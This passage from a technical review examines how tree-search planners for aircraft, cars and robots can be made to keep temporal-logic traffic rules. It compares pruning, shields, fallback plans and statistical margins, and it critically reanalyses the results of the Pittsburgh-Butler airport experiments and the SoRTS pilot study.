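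A program can also learn the formula from data. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) starts with recordings of acceptable behaviour and creates bad examples by altering them, for instance by making a vehicle speed or follow too closely. An evolutionary search then looks for an STL formula that separates the two sets. From recordings of people remotely steering robots along pavements, it produced 17 "always" clauses, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres.

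Nukapotula and colleagues tested this formula on simulated robots that moved among people. It flagged 52% of 1,696 cases in which a robot touched a person and raised a false alarm in 22% of 2,599 cases without contact. It also rejected about 22% of the original recordings, all of which counted as acceptable. The learned formula depends heavily on which bad examples the researchers think of. When they left out all altered recordings about crowd density, the formula kept only 4% of the detection those recordings had added. The guarantees in *EvoPlan* therefore apply to the learned formula, as Nukapotula and colleagues say, and not to the norms it is meant to capture.

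### Whether the available manoeuvres can keep the rule

The published description of the aircraft planner's 30 motion primitives lists speeds of 70 and 90 knots, climbs or descents at 500 feet per minute, and turns of 45 or 90 degrees. With turns in both directions and straight flight, these values give only 20 combinations, so the library probably also includes level flight.

Since every primitive lasts 20 seconds, each one changes the altitude by 167 feet or not at all. Suppose a rule requires the aircraft to fly the whole downwind leg within 50 feet of 1,000 feet. An aircraft that starts at 2,060 feet can level off at 1,060 or 893 feet but at no altitude in between, so no sequence of primitives satisfies this rule, however long the search runs. Headings have the same problem. An aircraft that starts 20 degrees off the runway direction is still at least 20 degrees off at the end of every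 primitive, because each turn is a multiple of 45 degrees.

The engineer can add more primitives or shorter ones, but this makes the search harder. With 60 primitives instead of 30, there are eight times as many sequences of three manoeuvres. Letting a controller adjust the last few degrees and feet after the search has chosen a manoeuvre takes less computation, but the program must then compute the robustness of the adjusted path.

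Other traffic can also make compliance impossible. A car with a lorry close behind it and a stopped vehicle ahead may have no trajectory that keeps both required gaps. The planner then needs a ranking of the rules, because the formula alone doesn't determine which one to break.

A failed search does not prove that compliance is impossible, since the search may have missed a compliant sequence. The robustness interval for unfinished trajectories can sometimes provide that proof. If its upper end is negative for every manoeuvre at the root, no continuation satisfies the formula, and the planner can report this instead of continuing the search.

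### What the convergence theorem covers

Monte Carlo tree search has a well-known convergence theorem, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. They proved it for UCT, a version of the search that selects the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where C is a constant and Q and N are the same averages and visit counts as before. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, extend the theorem to searches that estimate a new state's value by random simulation, which is the usual practice. Their version makes the following assumptions:

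- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead.
- The total reward of every path lies between 0 and 1. Any bounded reward can be rescaled to fit.
- Every path has its own node in the tree, even if two paths lead to the same state.

Then, after n simulations, the expected value at the root differs from the best achievable expected reward by at most a constant times ln(n)/n. The probability that the highest-valued action is not optimal approaches zero as n grows.

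"Optimal" here means that the action has the highest expected reward. The aircraft planner's reward is v + c₂h, where v is the value from the traffic map and h is the robustness. Suppose one trajectory has v = 0.9 and h = −0.1, and another has v = 0.3 and h = 0.2. With c₂ = 1, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, so a search that converges perfectly will choose the first trajectory, which breaks the rule. It would choose the second only if c₂ were above 2. More computing time helps the planner maximise the combined reward, which can lead to more violations.

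The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the aircraft planner. Aloor and colleagues mention the convergence of UCT as a reason for using tree search, but their exploration bonus, unlike the one in UCT, depends on the learned planner's prior and has no logarithm. An action with a prior of zero never gets a bonus. The planner also stores its averages by state and action, which can merge paths that the theorem treats as separate.

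The theorem would apply to a search that used the UCT bonus, gave every path its own node, and rewarded only the robustness of the complete path, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a model without randomness, this search would converge on the most robust path of the chosen length. If any path of that length complied with a positive margin, the most robust path would too.

With random outcomes, even this version could converge on an action that breaks the rule more often than another available action. Suppose one action always yields a robustness of 0.3, while another yields 1 90% of the time and −5 the other 10%. The second has the higher average, 0.4, but breaks the rule one time in ten. Rewarding each path with 1 if it complies and 0 if it doesn't would make the average equal to the probability of compliance, but a near miss would then score the same as a severe violation.

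Convergence also does not guarantee success within a particular time budget. With 30 primitives, there are 900 sequences of two manoeuvres, 27,000 of three and 810,000 of four. The default of 50 simulations can reach fewer than 0.2% of the three-step sequences. If 27 of the 27,000 sequences comply, 50 random draws would find one of them about 5% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 draws. A guided search does better when the prior or the robustness of partial paths steers it toward compliant sequences. It loses much of this advantage when the robustness stays flat for several manoeuvres, as it can between the legs of the landing pattern.

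Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' experiments with Pac-Man show how slowly extra search time can improve results. The player has to eat all the food pills in a maze without touching a ghost. On a small grid with four randomly moving ghosts, a plain UCT search won 17% of games. It won 26% with roughly three times as many nodes in its tree.

### From a good sequence to the next manoeuvre

Even if the search finds a complying sequence, the aircraft planner may choose a different manoeuvre, because it draws one at random in proportion to the visit counts. If 45 of the 49 visits at the root went to the complying manoeuvre, the planner picks it with a probability of 92%. Over twelve such decisions, or four minutes of flight, the chance of picking the complying manoeuvre every time is only 36%. The aircraft may be able to recover later if the rule is an "eventually" rule, but a single non-complying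 manoeuvre is enough to permanently violate an "always" rule.

A longer search reduces this risk, but slowly. Suppose a complying action has a combined average Q + c₂H 0.3 higher than a violating one, the violating action has a prior of 0.3, and c₁ is 1. The search keeps returning to the violating action until its bonus, 0.3 · √N/(1 + n), drops to about 0.3, where N is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of visits to that action. This happens at n ≈ √N. The violating action therefore gets about 10% of the visits in a search of 100 simulations and about 1% in a search of 10,000, so a tenfold reduction in risk takes a hundred times as many simulations.

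Flying the most visited manoeuvre removes the random draw. The planner also has to keep the rest of the sequence, because it discards its tree after each manoeuvre and the next search may fail to find the remaining steps. It can store the best complying sequence found so far and replace it only with another complying one. If the flight model is accurate, the rest of a complying sequence still satisfies the formula when the program scores it together with the path already flown.

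### Pruning branches that break the rule

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues remove branches that violate the rule instead of scoring them lower. They call the rule a symbolic advice, a logical formula that is true or false for each finite path. Within the tree, the search considers only actions that the advice allows. When it estimates the value of a new state by random simulation, it samples only simulations that satisfy the advice.

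An allowed action has to remain safe whatever the surroundings do next. For Pac-Man, a move is allowed if, for every possible response of the ghosts, Pac-Man has a safe next move, and so on up to the chosen depth. In logical notation, the condition alternates between "for all" and "there exists":

∀s₁ ∃a₁ ∀s₂ ∃a₂ … the path satisfies the advice

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that can follow, and a₁, a₂ and so on are Pac-Man's moves. A general-purpose logic solver checks the condition during the search.

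Their second theorem shows that UCT still converges with this pruning, under two additional assumptions about the advice used for selection. The advice must be strongly enforceable, meaning that the planner can always follow it without running out of allowed actions, whatever the environment does. The pruning must also leave at least one optimal strategy available. The advice used for random simulations doesn't have to meet either condition.

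Many traffic rules fail the second assumption because breaking them can increase the reward. For example, if the reward counts only travel time and crossing a solid line saves time, the optimal strategy crosses it. The search still converges on the best strategy in the pruned tree, which Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove without the second assumption. They need that assumption only to show that this strategy is also the best in the full tree, and an engineer who wants the best legal trajectory does not need that result.

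The more serious limitation is that safety cannot always be enforced. With several ghosts, Pac-Man sometimes has no strategy that avoids all of them, and the program then switches pruning off and allows every move. To save time, the researchers also checked safety only three moves ahead, although the search looked ten moves ahead. The table gives the share of games won on the small grid.

| Player | Four random ghosts | One chasing ghost, three random |
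|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 17% | 11% |
| Pruned selection only | 25% | 16% |
| Restricted simulations only | 71% | 27% |
| Both | 85% | 33% |
| People | 44% | 24% |

Pac-Man loses by touching a ghost, which the advice forbids. With both kinds of advice, the program still lost 15% of games against random ghosts and 66% when one ghost chased Pac-Man. Pruning greatly improved its play, but the guarantee often failed because the rule was no longer enforceable or the danger was more than three moves away.

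Most of the improvement came from restricting the random simulations, which the aircraft planner doesn't use, so pruning its tree might help less than the 85% suggests. Pruning also slows the search. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' program took 200 seconds per move without advice and about three times as long with both kinds. A reduced version on a laptop took 5 seconds per move and won 76% of games.

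To speed this up, Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to imitate the exact advice in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*. They compute correct answers offline and collect more training data where the network's decisions differ from those answers. As they point out, a network that is almost always right can still make mistakes at crucial moments. A search that prunes by the network's output therefore no longer has the guarantee of exact advice.

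Pruning works best for "always" rules, because the upper end of the robustness interval turns negative as soon as a branch breaks the rule. The landing formula is harder to use for pruning, because a branch of three manoeuvres is usually too short to complete the pattern. Requiring full compliance within those manoeuvres would remove nearly every branch, while requiring only that compliance remain possible later would remove almost none.

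### Shields

A shield is a separate component that blocks unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. In the original approach, a program analyses every state of the system in advance and lists the unsafe actions in each. The guarantee then covers the whole model and doesn't depend on how well the planner searches. But the small Pac-Man grid has about 10¹⁶ states and the large one about 10²³, which is too many to list. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues avoid this by checking only the states that the search reaches. If a shield exists, they can use it as advice for selection.

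Nukapotula and colleagues use a lighter version. For each action a driving policy could take, their shield predicts the next five steps. If the chosen action would break the learned formula and another vehicle or a pedestrian is close, the shield replaces it with the action whose prediction has the highest robustness. On Bench2Drive, a driving simulator benchmark, the shield reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7 without retraining the policy.

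Four collisions remained. Such a shield can fail to prevent a collision if even the best available replacement action has negative robustness, if the collision lies beyond the five predicted steps, or if other vehicles move differently from the prediction. The shield is a useful filter, but its guarantee is much weaker than that of a shield computed for every state.

### Checking the plan and keeping a fallback

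If a program only checks the finished plan, the vehicle needs a fallback for plans that fail. Suppose the vehicle already has a plan that keeps the rule and ends in a state where it can remain safely, such as standing at the roadside. At each decision, the program does the following:

1. It takes the next manoeuvre that the search proposes and adds a fallback, such as pulling over and stopping.
2. It computes the exact robustness of the combined plan, including the path already travelled.
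3. If the result is positive, the vehicle carries out the new manoeuvre and keeps the new fallback.
4. Otherwise, the vehicle continues with the fallback it already has.

Either way, the vehicle still has a complying plan at the next decision, so the same reasoning applies again. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the search is. A poor search delays the vehicle by making it stop more often, but it doesn't cause violations.

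The reasoning holds only if the vehicle starts with a complying plan, the fallback remains safe indefinitely, the check finishes in time and the model is accurate. The rule checker can also contain programming errors, and Manas and colleagues cite work that guards against these by proving the checker correct.

Finding a safe fallback is harder for an aircraft because it can't stop. It could fly a holding circle, which takes eight 45-degree turns and 160 seconds. This would satisfy an "always" rule, such as staying clear of a neighbouring airspace, until fuel ran low, but it would never satisfy the landing formula because the aircraft would never reach the final leg. A fallback for "eventually" rules has to include the landing itself, so the planner must find one complete approach that complies with the rules before the scheme can start.

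Nukapotula and colleagues check each planned path against the learned formula before their robot follows it. If the path fails, the robot replans from its current state. They tested this in a simulated factory with 9 to 15 people walking around. Four of five missions ended without a collision. In the fifth, the check correctly rejected bad plans, but the densest group of people left no admissible alternative within the time allowed, and the robot hit someone.

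Even a robot that stands still can break a rule about its distance to people, because a person can walk into it. An engineer can weaken the rule to "the robot never causes the contact", which a stopped robot can keep, but this is a different formula, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### When the world departs from the model

Pruning and plan checks both use a simulation. The aircraft planner's flight model ignores wind, but an uncorrected crosswind of 10 knots pushes an aircraft about 100 metres sideways during a 20-second manoeuvre. The planner measures the new position before its next decision, but by then the aircraft may have left the region.

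Other road users cause larger errors. Suppose a planner predicts that the car ahead will keep its speed, but the car brakes at 5 m/s². After two seconds, the car is 10 metres short of its predicted position, and a plan with a 10-metre margin has none left. Sensors also add errors. If a gap measured at 22 metres is really 19, a rule that requires 20 metres is already broken even though its computed robustness is positive.

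The simplest remedy is to require a robustness above ε, the largest possible error in any predicate's margin. A plan that meets this requirement follows the rule as long as ε is a correct bound. But an error bound that always holds for other drivers' behavior is very large, since any of them might brake as hard as possible. A planner that allows for this everywhere may never merge into traffic.

### Choosing the margin from data

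Conformal prediction replaces the guaranteed bound with one that holds at a chosen rate. Manas and colleagues describe its use in perception, where a program returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen confidence. The same calculation can set a margin for robustness.

For each of n earlier drives, the engineer records the planned robustness and the actual robustness. The difference between them is the shortfall. The engineer sorts the shortfalls from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable failure rate δ, and sets the margin ε to the shortfall at position

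k = (n + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 drives and δ = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest shortfall is 6 metres, the planner accepts only plans with robustness above 6 metres.

The calculation assumes that the new drive is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning every order of the n + 1 drives is equally likely. The new shortfall is then equally likely to take any rank, and it exceeds ε with probability at most δ. If it doesn't exceed ε and the planner accepted the plan, the actual robustness is positive and the vehicle follows the rule. The method doesn't need a model of the wind or other drivers.

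The 5% bound applies to the probability that a plan passes the test and then breaks the rule, not to the failure rate among accepted plans. If half of all plans pass, up to 10% of those could break the rule. The bound is also an average over all conditions, so that probability may be well above 5% in fog and below it in clear weather.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for example in a new city or season, or when the planner changes. A search that maximises predicted robustness tends to choose plans whose predictions are too optimistic. In He and colleagues' tests, for example, the robot turned towards the next zone too early. The engineer therefore has to collect the calibration drives with the same search and margin that the vehicle will use. This may take several rounds, because the margin comes from those drives.

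The guarantee also weakens as the number of decisions grows. If a flight involves 30 plans and each may fail with a probability of 5%, the individual bounds add up to 150%, which guarantees nothing. To limit the total to 5%, each plan's failure probability must be at most 1 in 600. The engineer then needs at least 599 calibration plans, because with fewer the position k lies beyond the end of the list. If the engineer instead uses one shortfall for each complete flight, only 19 flights are needed for a 5% failure rate, although the margin is then the largest of the 19 shortfalls and may be very wide.

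### Bounds on the worst outcomes

A failure rate does not measure how bad the failures are. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst outcomes. At α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost over the worst 10% of outcomes.

Their search subtracts a penalty from the usual selection score. For a single type of cost, the score is

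Q + reward bonus − λ · (estimated CVaR + allowance for uncertainty − remaining budget)

Unlike c₂ in the aircraft planner, the weight λ is adjusted by the search itself, which raises it when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. Risky branches still stay in the tree.

The main theorem is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that the result holds up to an error ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the estimated CVaR is within the threshold τ, the true CVaR is then at most τ + ε, provided that every node in the tree has at least N visits, where

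N = 4 · ln(2K/δ) / ( (1 − α)² · ε² )

and K is the number of cost types. For one cost, α = 0.9, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, this gives about 148,000 visits per node. The aircraft planner's default is 50 simulations for the entire tree.

The proof also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, but a tree search chooses each simulation based on earlier results. It sets the number of samples equal to the number of steps in the planning horizon, although these are different quantities. The theorem may be repairable, but the printed proof doesn't establish it for the search as described.

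A second version of the method allows for errors in the model. It adds ε₀/((1 − α)√N) to the estimated CVaR, where ε₀ is a constant and N is the number of visits to the state. If the enlarged estimate is within the threshold, the theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − 2/T² − 2 · e^(−2ε₀²)

that the true CVaR is too, where T is the number of simulations. With ε₀ = 1, this is at most 73%. To reach 95%, ε₀ must be at least 1.36. At α = 0.9 and 50 visits, the addition is then 1.9, which is more than the largest possible cost on a scale from 0 to 1. The addition only drops below 0.1 after more than 18,000 visits.

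Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in a simple traffic simulator. On the highway task, CVaR at the 0.9 level fell from 0.695 with plain search to 0.298 with the first version and 0.236 with the second, and the average reward rose. The budget was 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20-step horizon, but it is unclear whether the methods met it. If the reported figures are totals, even plain search stayed within the budget, but if they are averages per step, neither version did.

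None of these bounds involves an STL formula. An engineer could connect them by making the cost depend on how far the robustness falls below zero, assigned once at the end of the trajectory because robustness isn't a sum over steps. Even then, a limit on CVaR permits some violations. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a CVaR limit of 0.2 at α = 0.9 allows a crash in 20% of the worst tenth of outcomes, or 2% of all outcomes.

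### Comparison of the safeguards

The safeguards can be combined because pruning and plan checks address the search, while the statistical methods address the simulation. All of them assume the formula is correct.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Under which assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness as a heuristic | Nothing about compliance; with UCT, convergence to the highest combined reward | Unlimited simulations and a separate node for each path | One robustness calculation per step |
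| Pruning by exact advice | Every remaining path keeps the rule up to the depth of the check | The planner can enforce the rule, and the model includes every possible response of the surroundings | About three times slower in Pac-Man |
| Plan check with a fallback | The vehicle always has a complying plan | A safe fallback exists from the start, and the model is accurate | Frequent stops if the search is poor; hard to use for "eventually" rules |
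| Margin from conformal prediction | A plan passes the test and then breaks the rule with a probability of at most δ | New drives are exchangeable with the calibration drives | Calibration data, renewed after each change; more cautious plans |
| Tail-risk bound | The average cost of the worst outcomes stays near a limit, with high probability | Independent samples, and an estimate within the limit | Up to hundreds of thousands of visits per node |

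## Tests on aircraft at airports without a control tower

*Predicting Like A Pilot* (Patrikar, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 4% of the nearly 20,000 active airports in the United States have a control tower. At the others, pilots avoid collisions by watching for other aircraft, announcing their positions on a shared radio frequency and flying a common route around the runway. Aloor and colleagues tested their planner in a simulation of one such airport, Pittsburgh-Butler Regional in Pennsylvania.

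### The traffic pattern

The common route, called the traffic pattern, is a rectangle with the runway on one of its long sides. An arriving pilot joins the downwind leg, which runs parallel to the runway and opposite to the landing direction. At the end of it, the pilot turns onto the base leg, at right angles to the runway, and then onto the final leg, which is in line with the runway and descends to the touchdown point.

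The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023) recommends that pilots enter the downwind leg of the traffic pattern at a 45-degree angle, opposite the middle of the runway and already at pattern altitude. They should hold that altitude at least until they are beside the landing end of the runway, and begin the base turn when that end is diagonally behind them, at about 45 degrees.

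Very few of these procedures are mandatory. The regulations require only that aeroplanes approaching to land make their turns to the left, unless the airport publishes a right-hand pattern. The FAA does not regulate how pilots enter the pattern. It allows but discourages straight-in approaches, in which an aircraft lines up with the runway from far away and skips the downwind and base legs. A pilot who ignores the established procedures and endangers someone may still be investigated for careless or reckless operation.

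The landing formula requires the aircraft to reach the regions for the three legs in order. This is stricter than the law because it counts every straight-in approach as a violation. However, the formula has no condition on the direction of turns, the one thing the regulations require. It encourages left turns only because the engineer places the regions on the left side of the runway.

The formula also omits other aircraft, which cause much of the danger. Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, attribute frequent near mid-air collisions to reliance on voluntary radio calls. In a recording they analysed from Half Moon Bay, California, one aircraft was two miles out on a straight-in approach when another turned from the pattern towards the runway in front of it. The second aircraft moved aside after the first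 pilot complained on the radio. Darrell and colleagues treat this as a right-of-way violation by the pilot in the pattern. Only the aircraft on the straight-in approach would violate the landing formula.

### The TrajAir recordings

The demonstrations for the aircraft planner come from TrajAir, a dataset that Patrikar and colleagues recorded at Pittsburgh-Butler on 111 days between September 2020 and April 2021. A receiver at the airport picked up the positions that aircraft broadcast and the radar positions that ground stations relay for aircraft that cannot broadcast their own. The researchers converted these signals into one position per second for each aircraft and added the wind from the airport's weather reports. The processed data cover roughly the airspace within 5 km of the runway and below 6,000 feet.

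The airport has one runway, called Runway 8 for landings to the east and Runway 26 for landings to the west. Both directions have a left-hand pattern, so the downwind leg is north of the runway for Runway 8 and south for Runway 26. On a map, the recorded flights form two lobes, one on each side of the runway.

The lobes are wide because pilots vary the pattern. According to Patrikar and colleagues, the guidelines specify only the general shape, direction and altitude, and pilots adapt them to their experience, their aircraft, the weather and nearby traffic. For instance, an aircraft that follows another on the downwind leg may delay its base turn to leave more space.

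The researchers' attempt to predict the flights gives some idea of how much the flights vary. A neural network received 11 seconds of flight for every aircraft, plus the wind, and predicted the next two minutes. The researchers scored only the best of its five predictions for each case, which was still 1.4 to 1.7 km from the aircraft's true position after two minutes. Assuming constant velocity gave errors of more than 4 km, so the flights have some structure that a network can learn. Part of the remaining error does not reflect pilots' habits, because the network had no information about where each pilot intended to go.

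Aloor and colleagues smoothed these trajectories but did not filter out those that deviate from the pattern, so the dataset is a realistic test of adding a rule afterwards.

### The experiment with one simulated aircraft

Aloor and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of a start and a goal. Each pair is either a take-off, from the runway to a region to the north, south, east or west, or a landing, from one of these regions to the runway. The planner joins 20-second manoeuvres from its library of 30 motion primitives until the aircraft reaches the goal or the step limit. The simulator contains a single aircraft and no wind, and it uses the same equations of motion as the search, so every manoeuvre ends exactly where the planner predicted. The researchers used a small desktop computer to show that the planner can run in real time.

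The tests compared two learned policies. The first, trained by behaviour cloning, takes only the aircraft's recent path as input. The second, trained by goal-conditioned adversarial imitation, also takes the goal. Each policy served as the prior in a tree search, with and without the robustness term.

The success rate is the share of flights that reached their goal. The STL score is what Aloor and colleagues call the "normalized fraction of the STL robustness value satisfied", averaged over all flights. A higher score is better. They do not give a formula for the normalisation. Each cell in the table shows the success rate followed by the STL score.

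| Flight | Cloning, plain search | Cloning, with robustness | Adversarial, plain search | Adversarial, with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off to the north | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 1.0 / 0.9 |
| Take-off to the south | 0.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.9 |
| Take-off to the east | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| Take-off to the west | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.9 |
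| Landing from the north | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Landing from the south | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.9 |
| Landing from the east | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.8 |
| Landing from the west | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| Total | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.8 |

The robustness term raised the total success rate and total STL score for both policies. The abstract summarises this as "60% improved performance" over methods without the term. Of these totals, only the success rate with the adversarial policy changed by that amount, rising 60 percentage points from 0.1 to 0.7. A relative improvement of 60% would have raised it only to 0.16. The success rate with behaviour cloning and both STL scores each rose by 40 points.

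Chance can't explain the change in the totals. If each planner flew 100 independent flights, 10 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 17%, and 70 successes with one between 60% and 78%. The rates for individual directions are much less certain. Aloor and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of flights per direction, but 100 flights split evenly among eight directions would give about 12 each. Four successes in 12 are compatible with a true rate between 14% and 61%, and ten in 12 with one between 55% and 95%.

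The gap between landings from the east (0.3) and the south (0.8) may be partly luck. Aloor and colleagues attribute the weaker landing results to the specific patterns an aircraft has to fly when it arrives from different sides. For example, an aircraft from the east landing on Runway 26 is already in line with the runway, but the formula requires it to leave that line, join the downwind leg and come back. The only flight they illustrate starts in the south-west and lands on Runway 26, which is an easy case because the aircraft meets the eastbound downwind leg at roughly the recommended angle.

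### How much of the gain comes from the rule

The table below averages the success rates over the four directions. Most of the improvement turns out to come from take-offs.

| Policy | Take-offs, plain | Take-offs, with robustness | Landings, plain | Landings, with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial imitation | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

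Take-offs account for about 90% of the gain with behaviour cloning and about 70% with adversarial imitation. But the take-off formula contains only a goal region and no traffic rule. If that region's margin is a distance, the robustness is minus the closest distance to the region so far, so a search that maximises it steers the aircraft towards the goal. Adding a term for the distance to the goal would give the same guidance without temporal logic.

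Plain search had very little information about the goal. The behaviour-cloning policy isn't given the goal, and the traffic map assigns each place the same value whatever the goal is. The goal therefore affects the search only when a simulated path enters a goal region. Each manoeuvre covers less than a kilometre, so a shallow tree will seldom get that far. The success rate of 0.2 probably reflects this lack of guidance more than any failure of the policy to follow rules.

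The adversarial policy does receive the goal, but with plain search it reached the goal on even fewer take-offs. Aloor and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the goal has little effect on the predicted path over a single 20-second manoeuvre, or perhaps the traffic map, which favours busy airspace, keeps steering the aircraft back towards the airport. Either way, the baseline is weak, which makes a large improvement over it less impressive.

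Landings test the rule more directly, and with the adversarial policy their success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.58. But the formula includes a goal as well as a rule, since its last region leads to the runway. Separating the two effects would require testing a search guided only by distance to the runway. If that search had a success rate of 0.55, the formula's order of legs would have contributed almost nothing to the result, whereas a rate of 0.25 would mean the order contributed most of the gain. Aloor and colleagues tested no other goal-directed heuristic. They argue, plausibly, that a single fixed set of waypoints would not cover all the ways to land safely, but they did not compare their planner with one that follows waypoints.

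With behaviour cloning, robustness barely helped on landings. The success rate with the rule was 0.2 from every direction, which was lower than the rate without the rule for arrivals from the west. One likely reason is that the landing formula's robustness can stay flat between legs, so the prior has to guide the aircraft through the turns, and a weak prior limits how much the formula can help. The two policies differ in training and in whether they know the goal, so it is unclear from this experiment which difference matters.

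The success rate is also limited as evidence of rule-following because it counts every arrival, even when the aircraft flies straight in to the runway instead of following the traffic pattern. Only the STL score measures how well the aircraft follows the pattern, and it comes from the same robustness that the search tries to raise. A higher score therefore shows that the search works, but not that a flight instructor would approve of the landings.

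The score is also hard to interpret. A take-off satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the goal, so a score that measured the share of compliant flights would equal the success rate. On take-offs to the west with plain search, behaviour cloning had a success rate of 0.3 and a score of 0.1, while adversarial imitation had a success rate of 0.0 and a score of 0.4. The score evidently includes partial credit, and much of it can come from failed flights, so a landing score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of landings followed the pattern. A count of flights with positive robustness would have been more informative.

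### A related search tested with human pilots

*SoRTS* (Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar tree search alongside real pilots. Several of its authors also worked on the STL planner, and both planners use the same TrajAir data, 20-second manoeuvres and map of recorded traffic. But the *SoRTS* planner, Social Robot Tree Search, follows a reference path instead of a formula. The researchers built a library of these paths from TrajAir flights that comply with the FAA's pattern.

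The search selects the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + c₁ · P_S(s,a) + c₂ · P_R(s,a)

where Q is again the average value from the traffic map. P_S comes from a network that predicts how all the aircraft nearby will move, and it includes a bonus that shrinks as the search tries the action more often. P_R is an average of how well the action fits the reference path. It takes the place of average robustness in the STL planner's score. In the tests, c₁ was 2 and c₂ was 5.

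Other changes make the planner more cautious. It removes branches that lead to a collision, and it flies the most visited manoeuvre instead of drawing one at random. Its tree alternates its own moves with those of the nearest other aircraft. It chooses from 252 manoeuvres, and its traffic map distinguishes between wind directions, so it doesn't mix the flows for the two landing directions.

Navarro and colleagues connected X-Plane 11, a detailed commercial flight simulator, to an autopilot program. They recruited 26 FAA-certified pilots (14 private, eight commercial, three student and one airline transport), who had 986 flight hours on average. Each pilot flew three landings while a second aircraft tried to land on the same runway. A human pilot controlled the second aircraft in one landing, SoRTS in another and a simpler planner in the third, in random order. The two aircraft approached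 from different directions, which stayed the same for all three of a pilot's landings.

The simpler planner looks only one manoeuvre ahead. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the reference term (weight 0.3) and the prediction term (weight 0.7). Besides looking further ahead, SoRTS gives the reference path the larger weight and checks for collisions in its tree.

After each landing, the pilots rated the other aircraft on a five-point scale. Their trust in it correlated most strongly with how comfortable they felt (0.92) and how smoothly it flew (0.81), and less strongly with its adherence to FAA guidelines (0.76) and perceived collision risk (−0.56). Pilots may trust an aircraft because it visibly follows the pattern. They may also give an aircraft they already trust good marks for everything.

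Navarro and colleagues then combined the ratings that correlated best with trust into two scores. The efficiency score averages guideline adherence and smoothness. The safety score averages predictability and comfort, so it leaves out the pilots' rating of collision risk. The table gives the t-value for each comparison, and values of at least 2.06 count as significant.

| Comparison | Efficiency rating | Safety rating | Distance from reference path | Loss of separation |
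|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step planner and human | 3.12 | 3.06 | 5.78 | 1.32 |
| One-step planner and SoRTS | 3.02 | 2.63 | 2.11 | 0.40 |
| SoRTS and human | 0.42 | 0.32 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

Pilots rated SoRTS clearly above the one-step planner on both scores. They did not rate it measurably differently from the human pilot, and Navarro and colleagues conclude that its performance is comparable to that of a competent human. This goes a little too far. With 26 pilots, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about half a standard deviation, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. (The printed p-value for the safety rating, 0.322, repeats the t-value and is probably a misprint. It should be about 0.75.)

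The flight data are also less favourable to SoRTS than the ratings are. The human pilot stayed significantly closer to the reference path than SoRTS did, and distance from that path is the study's nearest equivalent to a measure of rule-following. Loss of separation, the time that two aircraft spent less than 300 metres apart, did not differ significantly between any two of the human pilot, SoRTS and the one-step planner. The one-step planner came too close more often in the sample, but the difference could be due to chance.

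Because certified pilots are hard to recruit, Navarro and colleagues also ran simulations in which the same planner controlled every aircraft. They generated 100 episodes for each number of aircraft. An aircraft failed if it came within 200 metres of another, left its track or ran out of time.

| Aircraft | Success, SoRTS | Success, one-step planner | Separation failures, SoRTS | Separation failures, one-step planner |
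|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 88.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 74.7% | 12.7% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 74.0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 69.4% | 16.4% | 21.2% |

The paper's claimed improvement of up to 17.9% is relative, from 69.4% to 81.8% with five aircraft, or 12.4 percentage points. SoRTS was better in every setting. But with five aircraft, about one in six still came within 200 metres of another, even though the search removes branches that end in a collision. The search tree contains only the nearest aircraft, and other aircraft may do something the planner did not predict. Navarro and colleagues also assumed perfect knowledge of every aircraft's position and intended goal, which radio calls at a real airport would not ensure.

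Looking ahead did not bring the aircraft closer to the recommended route. Successful aircraft averaged about 2 km from their reference paths under both planners. That is a large distance for a traffic pattern. Timing may explain part of it if the measure compares positions at the same moment, because an aircraft that is on the path but late would then count as far from it.

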